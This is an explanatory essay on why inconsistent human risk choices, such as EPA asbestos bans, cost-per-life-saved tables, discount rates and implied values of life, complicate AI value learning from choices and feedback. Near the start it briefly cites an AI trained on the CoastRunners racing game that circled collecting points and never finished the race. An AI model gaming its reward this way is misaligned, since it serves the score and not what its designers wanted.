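# Inconsistent human risk tolerances as a problem for AI value learning

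## What value learning is and why inconsistent risk choices trouble it

Value learning is the attempt to build an AI that infers what people value from their choices, statements or feedback, instead of pursuing a goal that its designers fixed in advance. Fixed goals tend to leave out things that people care about. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an AI trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Learning from people avoids such omissions only if their choices reflect consistent values, and choices about deadly risks often do not. People and governments pay very different amounts to prevent one death, depending on the hazard, the law and the victim.

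Two decisions by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) show the difficulty. When the agency considered banning asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung and other cancers, it decided product by product. It banned asbestos in automatic transmission components, at an estimated cost of $200,000, to avoid 0.0004 cancer cases, or $500 million per case. It left asbestos packing on the market, although a ban would have avoided 0.0114 cases for $490,000, or about $43 million per case. Van Houtven and Cropper (1996) took these figures, in 1989 dollars, from the agency's own estimates in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*. A federal appeals court later overturned the ban. In June 2026 the EPA was before the same court again to defend a newer ban, Borst (2026) reported in *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*.

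The agency's ban at $500 million per case suggests that it valued preventing a cancer at $500 million or more, but its refusal of a ban at $43 million per case suggests a value below $43 million. An AI trying to learn that value from the two decisions could not find a single figure that fits both. One of the decisions may have been a mistake, or the agency may have cared about some difference between the products that the estimates leave out.

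### How an AI learns values from choices

Value learning draws mainly on observed behaviour and on people's comparisons of options. In inverse reinforcement learning, the AI observes how someone acts and infers a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people pick the better of two outputs, and developers fit a reward function to those choices.

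Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that both kinds of data fit one scheme. In each case a person chooses from a set of options and approximately maximises reward. For a comparison, the set is the two options on the screen. For observed behaviour it is everything the person could have done instead, which the learner has to guess, and a bad guess can spoil the inference. The usual model then makes better options exponentially more likely:

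P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum is over all available options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β approaches infinity, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1. The learner starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and uses Bayes' rule to give more probability to those that make the observed choices likely.

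This model treats the contradiction in the asbestos decisions as noise. Suppose the EPA valued an avoided cancer case at $10 million. Banning the transmission components then produced $4,000 of benefit at a cost of $200,000, a net loss of $196,000. Banning the packing would have meant a net loss of $376,000. An agency that never erred would have banned neither. But if reward is net benefit in millions of dollars and β is 1, the model gives a 45% chance of banning the components and a 59% chance of leaving the packing alone, so the pair of decisions is unsurprising. Even at β = 10, where the chances are 12% and 98%, the pair remains possible. The model makes such noise fairly likely because so little money was at stake in either decision.

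That may be the right reading of these two products, but the learner should not apply it to everything, because the model assumes that people err at random around their true values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people depart from this model systematically: they misjudge very small and very large probabilities, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and change their answers with the wording of the question. All three tendencies affect choices about rare and deadly hazards.

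### Revealed and stated preferences

An observer can infer someone's preferences from what they choose (revealed preferences) or from what they say, for example in a survey (stated preferences). Economists who study safety use both. They compare wages in more and less dangerous jobs to see how much extra pay workers get for the added risk, and they ask people how much they would pay to make a hazard less likely to kill them.

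Behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people face, as Gabriel points out, so it reveals little about emergencies. A survey can cover any situation, but respondents do not have to pay what they say they would pay. The comparisons used to train chatbots fall between the two, since the rater makes a real choice but does not have to live with the outcome.

Economists and philosophers also disagree about what a preference is. One tradition in economics defines it as the pattern of a person's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers regard it as a judgment that explains the choices. If they are right, a choice can fail to reflect a preference, and the learner has to work out when that happens. This problem doesn't arise if a preference is only the pattern of choices, and in that case the EPA's choices were its preferences.

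### Statistical lives and what they cost

Safety rules usually reduce the risk of death slightly for many people, rather than saving people who can be identified in advance. Economists add up these reductions and count each expected death prevented as one statistical life. For example, cutting the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for 100,000 people saves one statistical life a year, as does cutting it by 1 in a million for a million people.

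The value of a statistical life, or VSL, is the total that a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay an average of $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, they could expect one fewer death, and their VSL is 100,000 × $50 = $5 million. This does not mean that any one of them would accept death for $5 million. The White House budget office warned agencies in 2003 that the term does not apply to an identifiable person or to very large reductions in individual risk. The VSL also changes with prices and incomes. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars,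 compared with $9.1 million for 2012.

A VSL describes how much money people would give up for safety, whereas the cost per life saved is the net cost of a particular safety measure divided by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent. (The asbestos figures are per cancer case, which is lower than the cost per death if some patients survive.) When the cost per life saved is below the VSL, the people protected value the safety at more than it costs.

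The cost per life-year saved divides the same net cost by the years of life that the measure is expected to add. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) used this ratio to compare hundreds of American measures. It can rank measures differently from the cost per life saved. Suppose two measures each cost $5 million and prevent one death, the first among people with 40 years left to live and the second among people with 10. Both cost $5 million per life saved, but the first costs $125,000 per life-year and the second costs $500,000. A government that adopted the second measure and rejected a third at $300,000 per life-year would look inconsistent to an analyst who counts years, but might look consistent to one who counts deaths.

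### Several things that people call inconsistency

In the asbestos pair, the agency's decisions imply different prices for avoiding the same expected number of cancers.

Different attitudes to gambles are another matter. A risk attitude is how a chooser weighs gambles against sure outcomes with the same expected result. An official who prefers a measure certain to save ten people to one that will save either thirty or nobody, with eleven expected, shows caution about gambles and has not put two prices on a life. Such caution can still break the standard theory of rational choice, on which people should maximise expected utility, the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. The best-known case is the Allais paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out with sums of money. Offer people $2,400 for certain, or else a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500,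 a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They tend to take the certain sum. Then offer them a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, and they tend to take the larger prize. With the utility of nothing set at zero, the preference for the certain sum requires that

0.34 · u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500)

and the preference for the larger prize requires the reverse. No assignment of utilities to sums of money satisfies both. Whether these people are making a mistake is in dispute. The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory on which they can be perfectly rational, because it lets a person's willingness to trade chances of something good for risks of something bad enter the calculation separately.

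The same person may also answer the same question differently on different days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the repeated cases changed around 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when many considerations conflicted. Some participants seemed to settle into a simpler rule that used fewer of the facts, while other participants' changes looked random.

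The patients were imaginary and the sessions spanned two weeks at most, so the experiment cannot show how stable a transplant committee's choices would be over a career. But it does undermine the common data-collection shortcut of asking each person only once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) argues that we cannot infer from a preference someone expresses once that they will express it again. An AI trained on a single session cannot distinguish a settled view from a passing one. If a person gives a different answer later because they have reflected, the later answer seems the better guide. If the answer changed because they were tired, the AI has no reason to favor either one.

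### One mind or many

All of these can occur within a single person. But much of the apparent inconsistency in public decisions comes from disagreement among people and institutions, each of which may be consistent on its own terms. In 2009 the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $6.0 million and the EPA at nearly $7.9 million, but nobody had to hold both figures at once. Laws also differ in ways that would lead two officials with identical values to different prices. Van Houtven and Cropper note that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets outdoor air quality standards under the Clean Air Act, while for industrial water pollution it must consider costs but not benefits.

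Institutions also change how they value lives. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that set the VSL for children at twice the adult figure in some of its calculations. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 because the doubling had little evidence behind it and other agencies use one figure for all ages (Federal Register, 2026). A month earlier, ABC News (2026) reported that the EPA would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The agency's head said that it would still consider lives saved, so an AI would be wrong to infer from the missing dollar value that the EPA values those benefits at zero.

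The asbestos pair is a harder case than these, since one agency made both decisions in the same rule, under a statute that required it to balance costs against benefits. But an agency consists of many people, and outside pressure may have affected the decision on only one of the products. The same question arises with chatbot training data, because developers usually pool the choices of many raters into one reward function. Two raters with firm, opposite views then look the same as one rater who cannot decide.

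### When a price difference is incoherent

Preferences are incoherent when no single consistent ranking of outcomes, described in the relevant detail, can represent them. The plainest sign is a loop, as when someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Starting with A, that person will pay a little for each exchange and end up with A again and less money, which decision theorists call a money pump. For a finite set of options, numbers can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that the person can compare any two options. Transitive means that if the person considers B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, they also consider C at least as good as A.

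The asbestos decisions pass this test. The EPA preferred banning transmission components to doing nothing, and preferred doing nothing to banning packing, so its ranking has no loop. The decisions conflict only under the further assumption that every expected cancer case avoided is worth the same amount of money. That assumption is attractive, particularly since both bans avoid only a small fraction of one case, but it is a claim about value that cannot be inferred from the two decisions.

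In other settings, people can have serious reasons to value equal reductions in the chance of death differently. They may care whether a death is sudden or prolonged, whether the victim took the risk voluntarily, and how old the victim is. The starting level of risk can matter as well. Van Houtven and Cropper give the example of Russian roulette: a player would pay more to remove the first of five bullets from the gun than to remove the last one, although each removal cuts the chance of death equally, because with five bullets loaded the player will probably not live to spend whatever money is left. The different prices in a case like this reflect only a difference in outcomes that people care about. Prices are incoherent when they differ even though the outcomes match in every relevant respect.

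Whether these choices are inconsistent depends on which differences between outcomes count as relevant. An AI could remove the contradiction by treating "cancer from transmission components" as a separate kind of outcome, with at least eleven times the weight of "cancer from packing". Every inconsistency can be removed this way, including the Allais paradox, and then the demand for consistency rules nothing out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to limit this. One is to prefer descriptions of outcomes that fit simply with the person's other preferences. The other is to restrict which differences someone may reasonably care about, which already assumes a view about values.

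### Three ways to respond

An AI that finds conflicting choices about risk still has to act. Under deference, it follows people's current choices or instructions, even when they conflict. Under coherence-based extrapolation, it replaces the inconsistent preferences with a consistent set that people would supposedly hold if they knew more or reasoned better. Under reflective equilibrium, it revises judgments about cases, such as the two asbestos products, and general principles, such as equal value for every life, against each other until they fit, and then acts on the result.

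## What the cost-per-life-saved studies found and what survives criticism

The two asbestos decisions are part of a single rule, but analysts have also compared hundreds of life-saving measures across government and medicine. Their tables are the main evidence that Americans spend very different amounts to prevent a death, and an AI developer looking for data on how people trade money against lives would probably start there. But many of the highest costs in the tables are for rules that no agency adopted, and the cost of preventing a cancer depends heavily on how the analyst treats deaths decades in the future.

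### How analysts build a cost-per-life table

An analyst calculates the net cost used in a cost-per-life-saved figure by taking what a measure costs everyone who has to pay for it, then subtracting any savings and the money value of benefits other than preventing deaths, such as avoided injuries. Costs often come years before benefits, so the analyst usually discounts both, dividing an amount that arrives t years from now by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate.

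*Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health*, by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), shows how OMB calculated the cost-effectiveness of a rule that required reflective markings on heavy trucks. The highway agency expected the rule to cost $228 million and bring $360 million of benefits, including $192 million from preventing 71 deaths, valued at $2.7 million each. OMB subtracted the other $168 million of benefits from the cost, which left $60 million, or about $845,000 per life saved. It then assumed that the average victim was 40 and would otherwise have lived another 39 years. At a 7% annual discount rate, those 39 years count as 13.3, so the rule cost about $63,000 per life-year. Without discounting, the cost would have been about $22,000 per life-year.

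Discounting also narrows the gap between young and old. For a rule on child car seats, OMB assumed the victims were 3 years old and had 75 years left to live, which discounting at 7% reduces to 14.3. A toddler then counts for only slightly more than a 40-year-old, even though counting life-years should give more credit for saving the young.

### Morrall's 44 rules

The best-known table comes from John Morrall, an OMB economist whose office reviewed new regulations. In *A Review of the Record*, Morrall (1986) collected the 44 federal health and safety rules for which he could find reasonably complete figures. These included 26 final rules, 10 proposals and 8 rules that agencies had rejected. Most of the figures are forecasts from the agencies' own analyses at the time of the decision.

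Morrall then adjusted the agencies' estimates. He discounted costs and benefits at 10% a year, and he treated 50 avoided hospital stays, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as equal to one avoided death. Where an agency had relied on the highest of several risk estimates, he chose a middle one or the one that seemed most reliable. In 12 cases he used published studies instead of the agency's estimate. For the chemical ethylene oxide, for example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had extrapolated from an animal experiment, and Morrall substituted an EPA estimate based on human data. He also cut the assumed effectiveness of many safety rules, often from 100% to about 50%. He generally left the cost estimates alone. He wrote that agencies have reasons to underestimate costs, but that firms often find cheaper ways to comply than expected.

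These are some of the rows in his table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*:

| Rule | Agency | Status in 1986 | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering columns | Highway safety | Final | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Stronger car side doors | Highway safety | Final | 480 | $1.3 million |
| Arsenic in workplaces | OSHA | Final | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
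| Asbestos | EPA | Proposed | 10 | $104.2 million |
| DES, a synthetic hormone, in cattle feed | Food and Drug Administration | Final | 68 | $132 million |
| Arsenic from glass manufacturing | EPA | Rejected | 0.25 | $142 million |
| Formaldehyde in workplaces | OSHA | Proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

The most expensive rule costs 720,000 times as much per life saved as the cheapest. That ratio depends on a proposal that was predicted to save one life in a century, and an estimate that small can easily be wrong by a large factor.

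Morrall gave more weight to the difference between kinds of hazard. Among the final and proposed rules, the median cost per life saved was $37.6 million for cancer rules and $500,000 for safety rules. He attributed much of this gap to the statutes. Safety laws generally require rules that are "reasonable" or "practicable", while health laws refer to absolute or nearly absolute protection. If he was right, part of the gap came from the laws Congress wrote, and the officials who issued the rules had limited power to change it.

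Morrall also compared the costs per life saved with 16 studies that put the value of a statistical life between $400,000 and $9.7 million. Ten of the 26 final rules cost $19 million or more per life saved, and he thought they very probably wasted money that could have saved more lives elsewhere. Those ten rules account for about 200 of the 5,381 lives a year that the final rules should save, while four rules on car design account for 4,030.

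### From 587 measures to 60,200 lives

Tammy Tengs and colleagues at Harvard widened the comparison to medicine and private behaviour. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* covers 587 measures. Where possible, the team revised published estimates to fit common definitions. The median measure cost $42,000 per life-year. The median was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury reduction, and $2.8 million for the control of toxins, almost 150 times the medical figure.

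Tengs and John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, then estimated how many lives were lost because of this pattern of spending. Their 1996 follow-up used the 185 measures for which they had national figures. According to Tengs's 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a think tank, experts estimated what share of the people who could benefit from each measure were already getting it. Tengs and Graham multiplied that share by the cost of reaching everyone to estimate current spending. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 life-years.

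Tengs and Graham then imagined reallocating the whole $21.4 billion. They funded the measure with the lowest cost per life-year first and worked up the list until the money ran out, at about $600,000 per life-year. This would have saved about 1.23 million life-years. In one of Tengs's examples, $45,000 a year is moved from controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants to screening the 20% of black newborns whom hospitals were not screening for sickle cell anaemia, which would add 192 life-years.

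Measured in lives, the gain was 60,200 a year. Alternatively, the country could save the same number of lives as before for $31.1 billion less. This saving exceeds the entire $21.4 billion because some measures, such as advising pregnant smokers to quit, save more money than they cost. Graham told Congress in 1995 that the existing allocation amounted to "statistical murder".

### Measures that never existed

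Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor who opposed Graham's 2001 nomination to run OMB's review of regulations, published the most detailed critique of his work with Tengs. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), she checked which of the measures had ever taken effect. Of the 185 measures in the follow-up, 90 were environmental. The EPA had implemented 11 of those and had never even proposed many of the others. The 90 included 31 bans on asbestos products. The EPA had decided against ten of those bans, and the appeals court threw out the other 21.

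The larger study had the same problem. Nine of its ten most expensive measures were toxin controls, and no agency adopted any of the nine. The most expensive measure was a control on chloroform from paper mills, at $99 billion per life-year. The government never proposed it, but Graham described it as an "EPA standard" that "imposes" this cost.

If nobody has adopted a measure, there is no spending to move elsewhere. Tengs responded to this point in a statement to the Senate committee that considered Graham's nomination. She said that the follow-up had assumed zero implementation for 20 of the 185 measures and that, according to the experts, firms might be carrying out some controls that no agency had required. By Heinzerling's count, this leaves at least 59 environmental measures that Tengs and Graham treated as partly or fully in effect although no regulation required them. Heinzerling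 found it implausible that firms would adopt them voluntarily. A company that controls its pollution pays the cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Tengs's 1997 report for the NCPA also wrongly describes the ban on asbestos in brake blocks as current practice, six years after the court had overturned it.

Heinzerling also found that some measures appeared more than once because different analysts had studied them. The larger study lists arsenic controls at glass plants at both $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year. The follow-up lists controls at phosphorus plants five times. If the reallocation moved money between two estimates of the same measure, some of the apparent gain came from a disagreement between analysts.

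The studies were also criticized for leaving out non-fatal illness, damage to ecosystems and any deaths that analysts could not quantify, which for toxic chemicals often meant all deaths except those from cancer. Tengs and Graham acknowledged that many measures had other benefits but did not adjust for them. A toxin control's estimated cost per life saved is therefore the same whether or not it also prevents nerve damage and protects a river.

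Heinzerling's criticism does much more damage to the claim that regulation kills 60,000 people a year than to the claim that Americans could save many more lives with the same money. Most of the money in the study, and most of the potential gain, seem to lie outside regulation. In her 1997 report, Tengs repeated the analysis for 139 government regulations alone. They cost $4.11 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $21.4 billion for all 185 measures, though these are net sums, so larger costs and savings may cancel out within them. The regulations could have saved another 117,000 life-years for the same cost, compared with about 636,000 for all 185 measures. According to Heinzerling, more than half of the potential gain was in medicine, and less than 2% could have come from moving resources around within the EPA.

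Tengs herself rejected the first claim. Referring to her two papers with Graham, she told the Senate committee, "We did not conduct an analysis of the output of the regulatory system." This is hard to reconcile with her 1997 report, in which she concluded from the 139 regulations that government rules save fewer lives than they could for the money. Graham had cited the 60,000 figure to the Senate in 1999 as evidence for a "smarter regulatory system".

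### How much a later death should count

Cancer usually appears long after exposure, so the discount rate matters more for cancer rules than for car safety rules. At Morrall's 10% rate, preventing a death 20 years from now counts as preventing 0.15 of a death today. At the 5% that Tengs and Graham used, it counts as 0.38, and at 3% as 0.55.

The choice of discount rate can change whether a rule seems worth its cost. Donohue (1999), in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, replied to an article in which Heinzerling had criticised Morrall's table. By Donohue's account, Morrall judged about 22 of the 44 rules too expensive for the lives they saved. Heinzerling cut that number to 11 by taking account of rules that agencies had never adopted and of Morrall's changes to the agencies' estimates. When she then set the discount rate to zero, only two were left. Donohue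 thought she could have made a major contribution by arguing for a rate below 10%. In his view, Morrall might have made the rules look too bad, but refusing to discount at all made them look too good.

Tengs defended discounting with the Keeler–Cretin paradox. If $1 million saves one life today and money earns 5% a year, the same $1 million, invested, could save 1.05 lives after one year and 1.10 after two. If a life counts the same whenever it is saved, waiting is always better, so nobody ever spends the money. Discounting lives at the same rate as money removes the advantage of waiting. Morrall argued more simply that, without discounting, a rule that saves 100 lives ten years from now is better than an equally expensive one that saves 99 lives now, which he considered absurd.

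Heinzerling replied that the paradox assumes that the cost of saving a life will not rise while the money sits in the bank, and that the agency can save the same people later. An agency that lets a factory release a carcinogen this year cannot undo the exposure by spending more in 2040. This seems right, so the paradox applies much more strongly to someone with a fund to spend now or later than to a regulator deciding whether to stop an emission. She also objected on moral grounds that, at a 5% discount rate, the deaths of a billion people 500 years from now matter less than one death today, and she doubted that most people would accept this.

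The value of a statistical life is what people would pay to reduce a risk, and a pollution rule reduces the risk as soon as exposure falls. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) point out in *Pricing the Priceless* that OMB nevertheless told agencies to discount from the later date when the death would have occurred. If the benefit is the reduction in risk, there is no delay to discount. People might still pay less to avoid a cancer in 30 years than a crash tomorrow, but analysts would have to study people's preferences to find that out, instead of assuming a fixed 10% rate.

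OMB reported that analysts generally agree on using the same discount rate for costs and health effects, but that opinions on what the rate should be range from about 3% to 7%. This is a problem for value learning because the rate reflects a judgment about how much future deaths matter. An AI trained on discounted figures would learn the analyst's judgment mixed with the agency's.

### What remains of the spread

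Among Morrall's final rules alone, the range falls from 720,000-fold to about 1,320-fold. The cost per life saved runs from $100,000 for steering columns to $132 million for the ban on DES in cattle feed. Morrall appears to have rounded the figures to the nearest $100,000, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 900 to 2,600. The spread does not depend on a few outliers. Without the six cheapest and the six most expensive rules, the remaining 14 still run from $500,000 to $27.6 million, a 55-fold range.

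The gap between safety and cancer rules also survives criticism. The median final safety rule cost $500,000 per life saved and the median final cancer rule about $27 million, or 54 times as much. Discounting could explain a good part of the gap. If the cancers would have appeared 20 years after exposure, discounting at 10% multiplies the cost per life saved by 6.7, and removing it leaves an eightfold gap. If they would have appeared after 30 years, the remaining gap is only about threefold. The other biases run in both directions. Heinzerling argued that risk estimates based mainly on white male workers understate the danger to more vulnerable people. Morrall thought that agencies overestimated cancer risks, and that counting life-years instead of lives would widen the gap because cancer mostly kills older people.

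Someone willing to pay up to $135 million per life saved would have made the same choice in all 34 of Morrall's settled decisions, because the most expensive rule that an agency adopted cost $132 million per life saved and the cheapest that an agency rejected cost $142 million. The 1,320-fold range in cost therefore does not show that anyone's values conflict. A $135 million limit would imply an extraordinarily high value of life, and several agencies made the decisions under different laws. Still, the list contains no pair like the asbestos bans, where one agency accepted the more expensive ban and refused the cheaper one.

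A single row in Morrall's table can hide large differences in cost. The table gives the EPA's whole asbestos proposal one average figure, $104.2 million per life. In Tengs's report for the NCPA, the bans on individual products range from about $29,000 per life-year for brake blocks to more than $66 million for transmission components, a wider range than the one across Morrall's final rules. Her report also includes a possible conflict between agencies. OSHA had considered but not implemented a standard for work in electric power generation at $59,000 per life-year, while the EPA had adopted controls on benzene from waste operations at $19 million. However, the Harvard team recorded implementation as of 1992, so its data would not distinguish a standard OSHA was still preparing from one it had rejected.

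### Later tables and reassessments

In *Saving Lives* (2003), Morrall extended his table to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001. He maintained that most of the specific criticism rested on "misrepresentations and mistakes", and he again found that rules on safety and heart disease saved lives more cheaply than rules on cancer. In *The Empirical Roots of the 'Regulatory Reform' Movement* (2006), the legal scholar Richard Parker argued that errors are built into any scorecard that uses only numbers. He disputed defenders' claims that the errors did not change the results, or that no alternative existed.

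OMB published another table, of ten rules from 1995 to 2000, in which costs were generally much lower. Nine of the ten cost $1.16 million or less per life-year even at the top of their ranges, and two saved more money than they cost. The tenth, a drinking-water rule on by-products of disinfection, ranged from less than zero to infinity because it might have saved 5,130 life-years a year or none. The uncertainty about this rule was larger than the differences between the other nine. OMB selected rules with enough information to calculate a ratio, so the table does not show that regulation as a whole had improved.

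Regulation can also have a good overall record despite a few very expensive rules. Hahn and Malik (2004) cite OMB's finding that the benefits of a decade of clean air rules were five to seven times their costs. Graham was running OMB's regulatory review by then. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, he later drew on that experience to argue that weighing costs against benefits had helped protect and advance valuable life-saving rules, despite its reputation for blocking them.

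People with less money spend less on their health, so a sufficiently expensive rule might cause more deaths than it prevents. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, estimate the break-even point at between $75.4 million and $123.2 million per life saved, in 2015 dollars. They derived it from the value of a statistical life and the share of extra income that people spend on health. Morrall's most expensive final rule, at $132 million in 1984 dollars, is above that range even before adjusting for inflation. If this estimate is right, such a rule causes more deaths than it prevents, so even someone who refuses to put a price on a life would have reason to oppose it.

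But the evidence for that point is mixed. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winning money made them less likely to die, and another found no effect on adult deaths. Broughel and Viscusi also compared their range with nine recent EPA air pollution rules. All nine rules save lives overall on the EPA's average estimates, although they doubt those estimates and think some of the rules might not.

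### Checks before using a table as training data

A developer should first find out whether anyone adopted the measure, and when. Morrall lists controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants as rejected in 1984, while Tengs's 1997 report lists them as fully in effect. Both can be correct, because agencies return to old questions, but the two decisions need different labels. Rejected rules should be labeled as refusals. Van Houtven and Cropper found that, other things being equal, the EPA was less likely to choose a standard the more it cost, so rules are often rejected because of their high cost. An AI that treated those rules as adopted would wrongly infer that the agency was willing to spend amounts it had refused to spend. A measure that nobody proposed, such as the $99 billion control on chloroform, reflects no decision.

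Tengs counted every cost to society regardless of who bore it. That makes sense for measuring total waste, but it doesn't show who made each decision. In her phosphorus example, the plants pay for the emission controls, while hospitals or insurers would pay for screening newborns, so no single person turned down a cheap way of saving lives in favour of an expensive one. The training data should therefore record who made each decision and what else that person or agency could have done with the money.

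A cost-per-life-saved figure that omits some of a rule's benefits can make a reasonable choice look like an overpayment. OMB estimated that one EPA rule on nitrogen oxides cost up to $714,000 per life-year, and noted that the figure excluded possible reductions in lung damage, harm to ecosystems and deaths from ozone. Other omissions, such as whether people chose the risk, have no obvious unit. Heinzerling and Ackerman compare a day of downhill skiing, a day of construction work and drinking about 20 litres of water containing arsenic at the old legal limit, which all carry roughly the same risk of death. People choose to ski, but nobody agrees to arsenic in the water. An AI that sees only deaths and dollars cannot learn that an official paid more to reduce a risk that people had not chosen.

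Finally, the developer needs to know whose estimate each figure is. Inferring what an agency valued requires the estimate the agency believed when it decided, even though the best current estimate is the right one for judging whether the rule was worth its cost. Morrall's corrections may have made his table more accurate about ethylene oxide while moving it away from what OSHA believed at the time. Discounting creates the same problem, because some agencies had policies against discounting benefits. Suppose such an agency approved a rule at $10 million per cancer death prevented, with the deaths 20 years away. An analyst who discounted those deaths at 10% a year would record $67 million per death, and an AI would infer that the agency was willing to pay almost seven times what it had in mind.

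## Estimating the value of life implied by a regulator's decisions

A cost-per-life table usually gives each rule's average cost per life saved, which depends on the hazards the agency happened to face as well as on how much it was willing to pay. The 21 asbestos bans for which the EPA had complete figures would have cost about $530 million and avoided about 201 cancer cases, or $2.6 million per case. One product, replacement drum brake linings, accounted for 136 of those cases and only $14 million of the cost. If the linings had been twice as dangerous, the average would have fallen to $1.6 million without any change in what the agency was willing to pay.

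Van Houtven and Cropper estimated the agency's implied value of life by finding the cost per life saved at which it stopped acting. This boundary is closer to a preference than an average is, because it also reflects the agency's decisions not to act and does not change when one cheap measure turns out to save more people. The cost of the most expensive ban is no better than an average. Van Houtven and Cropper point out that OMB could make the whole asbestos rule look bad by focusing on transmission components, at $500 million per case.

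Van Houtven and Cropper estimated this boundary for EPA decisions on 39 asbestos products, 245 uses of pesticides on food crops and 40 sources of toxic air pollutants. They chose substances that cause cancer because the agency more often had numerical risk estimates for them. They used the EPA's official estimates even where they thought those estimates were wrong.

### From yes-or-no decisions to a price

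For asbestos, the model says that the EPA bans a product when

aM + bC + u > 0

Here M is the number of cancer cases that the ban would avoid, C is its cost in millions of dollars, and u is everything unmeasured, such as political pressure. The weight a is positive and b is negative, because cost counts against a ban. If u were always zero, the agency would ban a product whenever aM exceeded −bC. Dividing both sides by M and by −b, which is positive, gives

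C/M < −a/b

The left side is the cost per cancer case avoided. The agency therefore switches from banning to not banning when this cost reaches −a/b, which is the implied value.

Real decisions don't follow the rule exactly, so u accounts for the exceptions. A probit model assumes that u follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever the values of M and C. The probability of a ban is then Φ(aM + bC), where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from that bell curve falls below x. This probability is 50% when aM + bC is 0 and about 98% when it is 2. The analyst chooses the a and b that make the agency's actual decisions most probable.

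Setting the standard deviation of u to 1 only fixes the units. If a, b and the standard deviation all doubled, the probabilities and −a/b would not change.

### What the asbestos decisions imply

The EPA had figures for both costs and cancers for 31 of the 39 products. With a constant term added, the fitted equation is

P(ban) = Φ(0.31 + 4.85M − 0.099C)

Dividing 4.85 by 0.099 gives about $49 million per cancer case avoided, in 1989 dollars. Van Houtven and Cropper report $48.6 million before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from $36.7 million to $60.6 million. These are ten of the products, with the chance of a ban that the equation gives each one:

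| Product | EPA decision | Cost ($ million) | Cancer cases avoided | Cost per case ($ million) | Chance of a ban in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drum brake linings (replacement) | Banned | 13.87 | 136.39 | 0.10 | Over 99% |
| Roof coatings | Banned | 75.63 | 1.91 | 39.5 | 98% |
| Asbestos-cement pipe | Banned | 178.53 | 4.00 | 44.6 | 98% |
| Asbestos-cement shingles | Banned | 31.66 | 0.41 | 77.0 | 20% |
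| Transmission components | Banned | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 500 | 61% |
| Packing | Not banned | 0.49 | 0.0114 | 43.0 | 62% |
| Beater-add gaskets (second group) | Not banned | 50.45 | 1.05 | 48.2 | 65% |
| Asbestos-reinforced plastics | Not banned | 40.58 | 0.66 | 61.8 | 30% |
| Acetylene cylinders | Not banned | 0.08 | 0.00003 | 2,667 | 62% |
| Asbestos diaphragms | Not banned | 2,314.75 | 0.21 | 10,817 | Under 1% |

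The equation gives better than even odds to the EPA's actual decision in 27 of the 31 cases. The exceptions are the shingles, the packing, the second group of gaskets and the acetylene cylinders. It correctly predicts the decision on transmission components, although their ban cost ten times the implied value per case, because so little money was at stake. Each extra million dollars of cost changes the sum by 0.099, so one standard deviation of u corresponds to about $10 million in cost. At $49 million per case, banning the transmission components was a net loss of only $180,000 and banning the packing was a net gain of about $70,000. These amounts are so small that the constant of 0.31 determines the odds for both products, and it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

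So we can learn almost nothing from the $49 million estimate about why the EPA treated those two products differently. The estimate comes mainly from decisions with more money at stake, such as the ban on pipe and the refusal to ban reinforced plastics, and only a few of those decisions are near the boundary.

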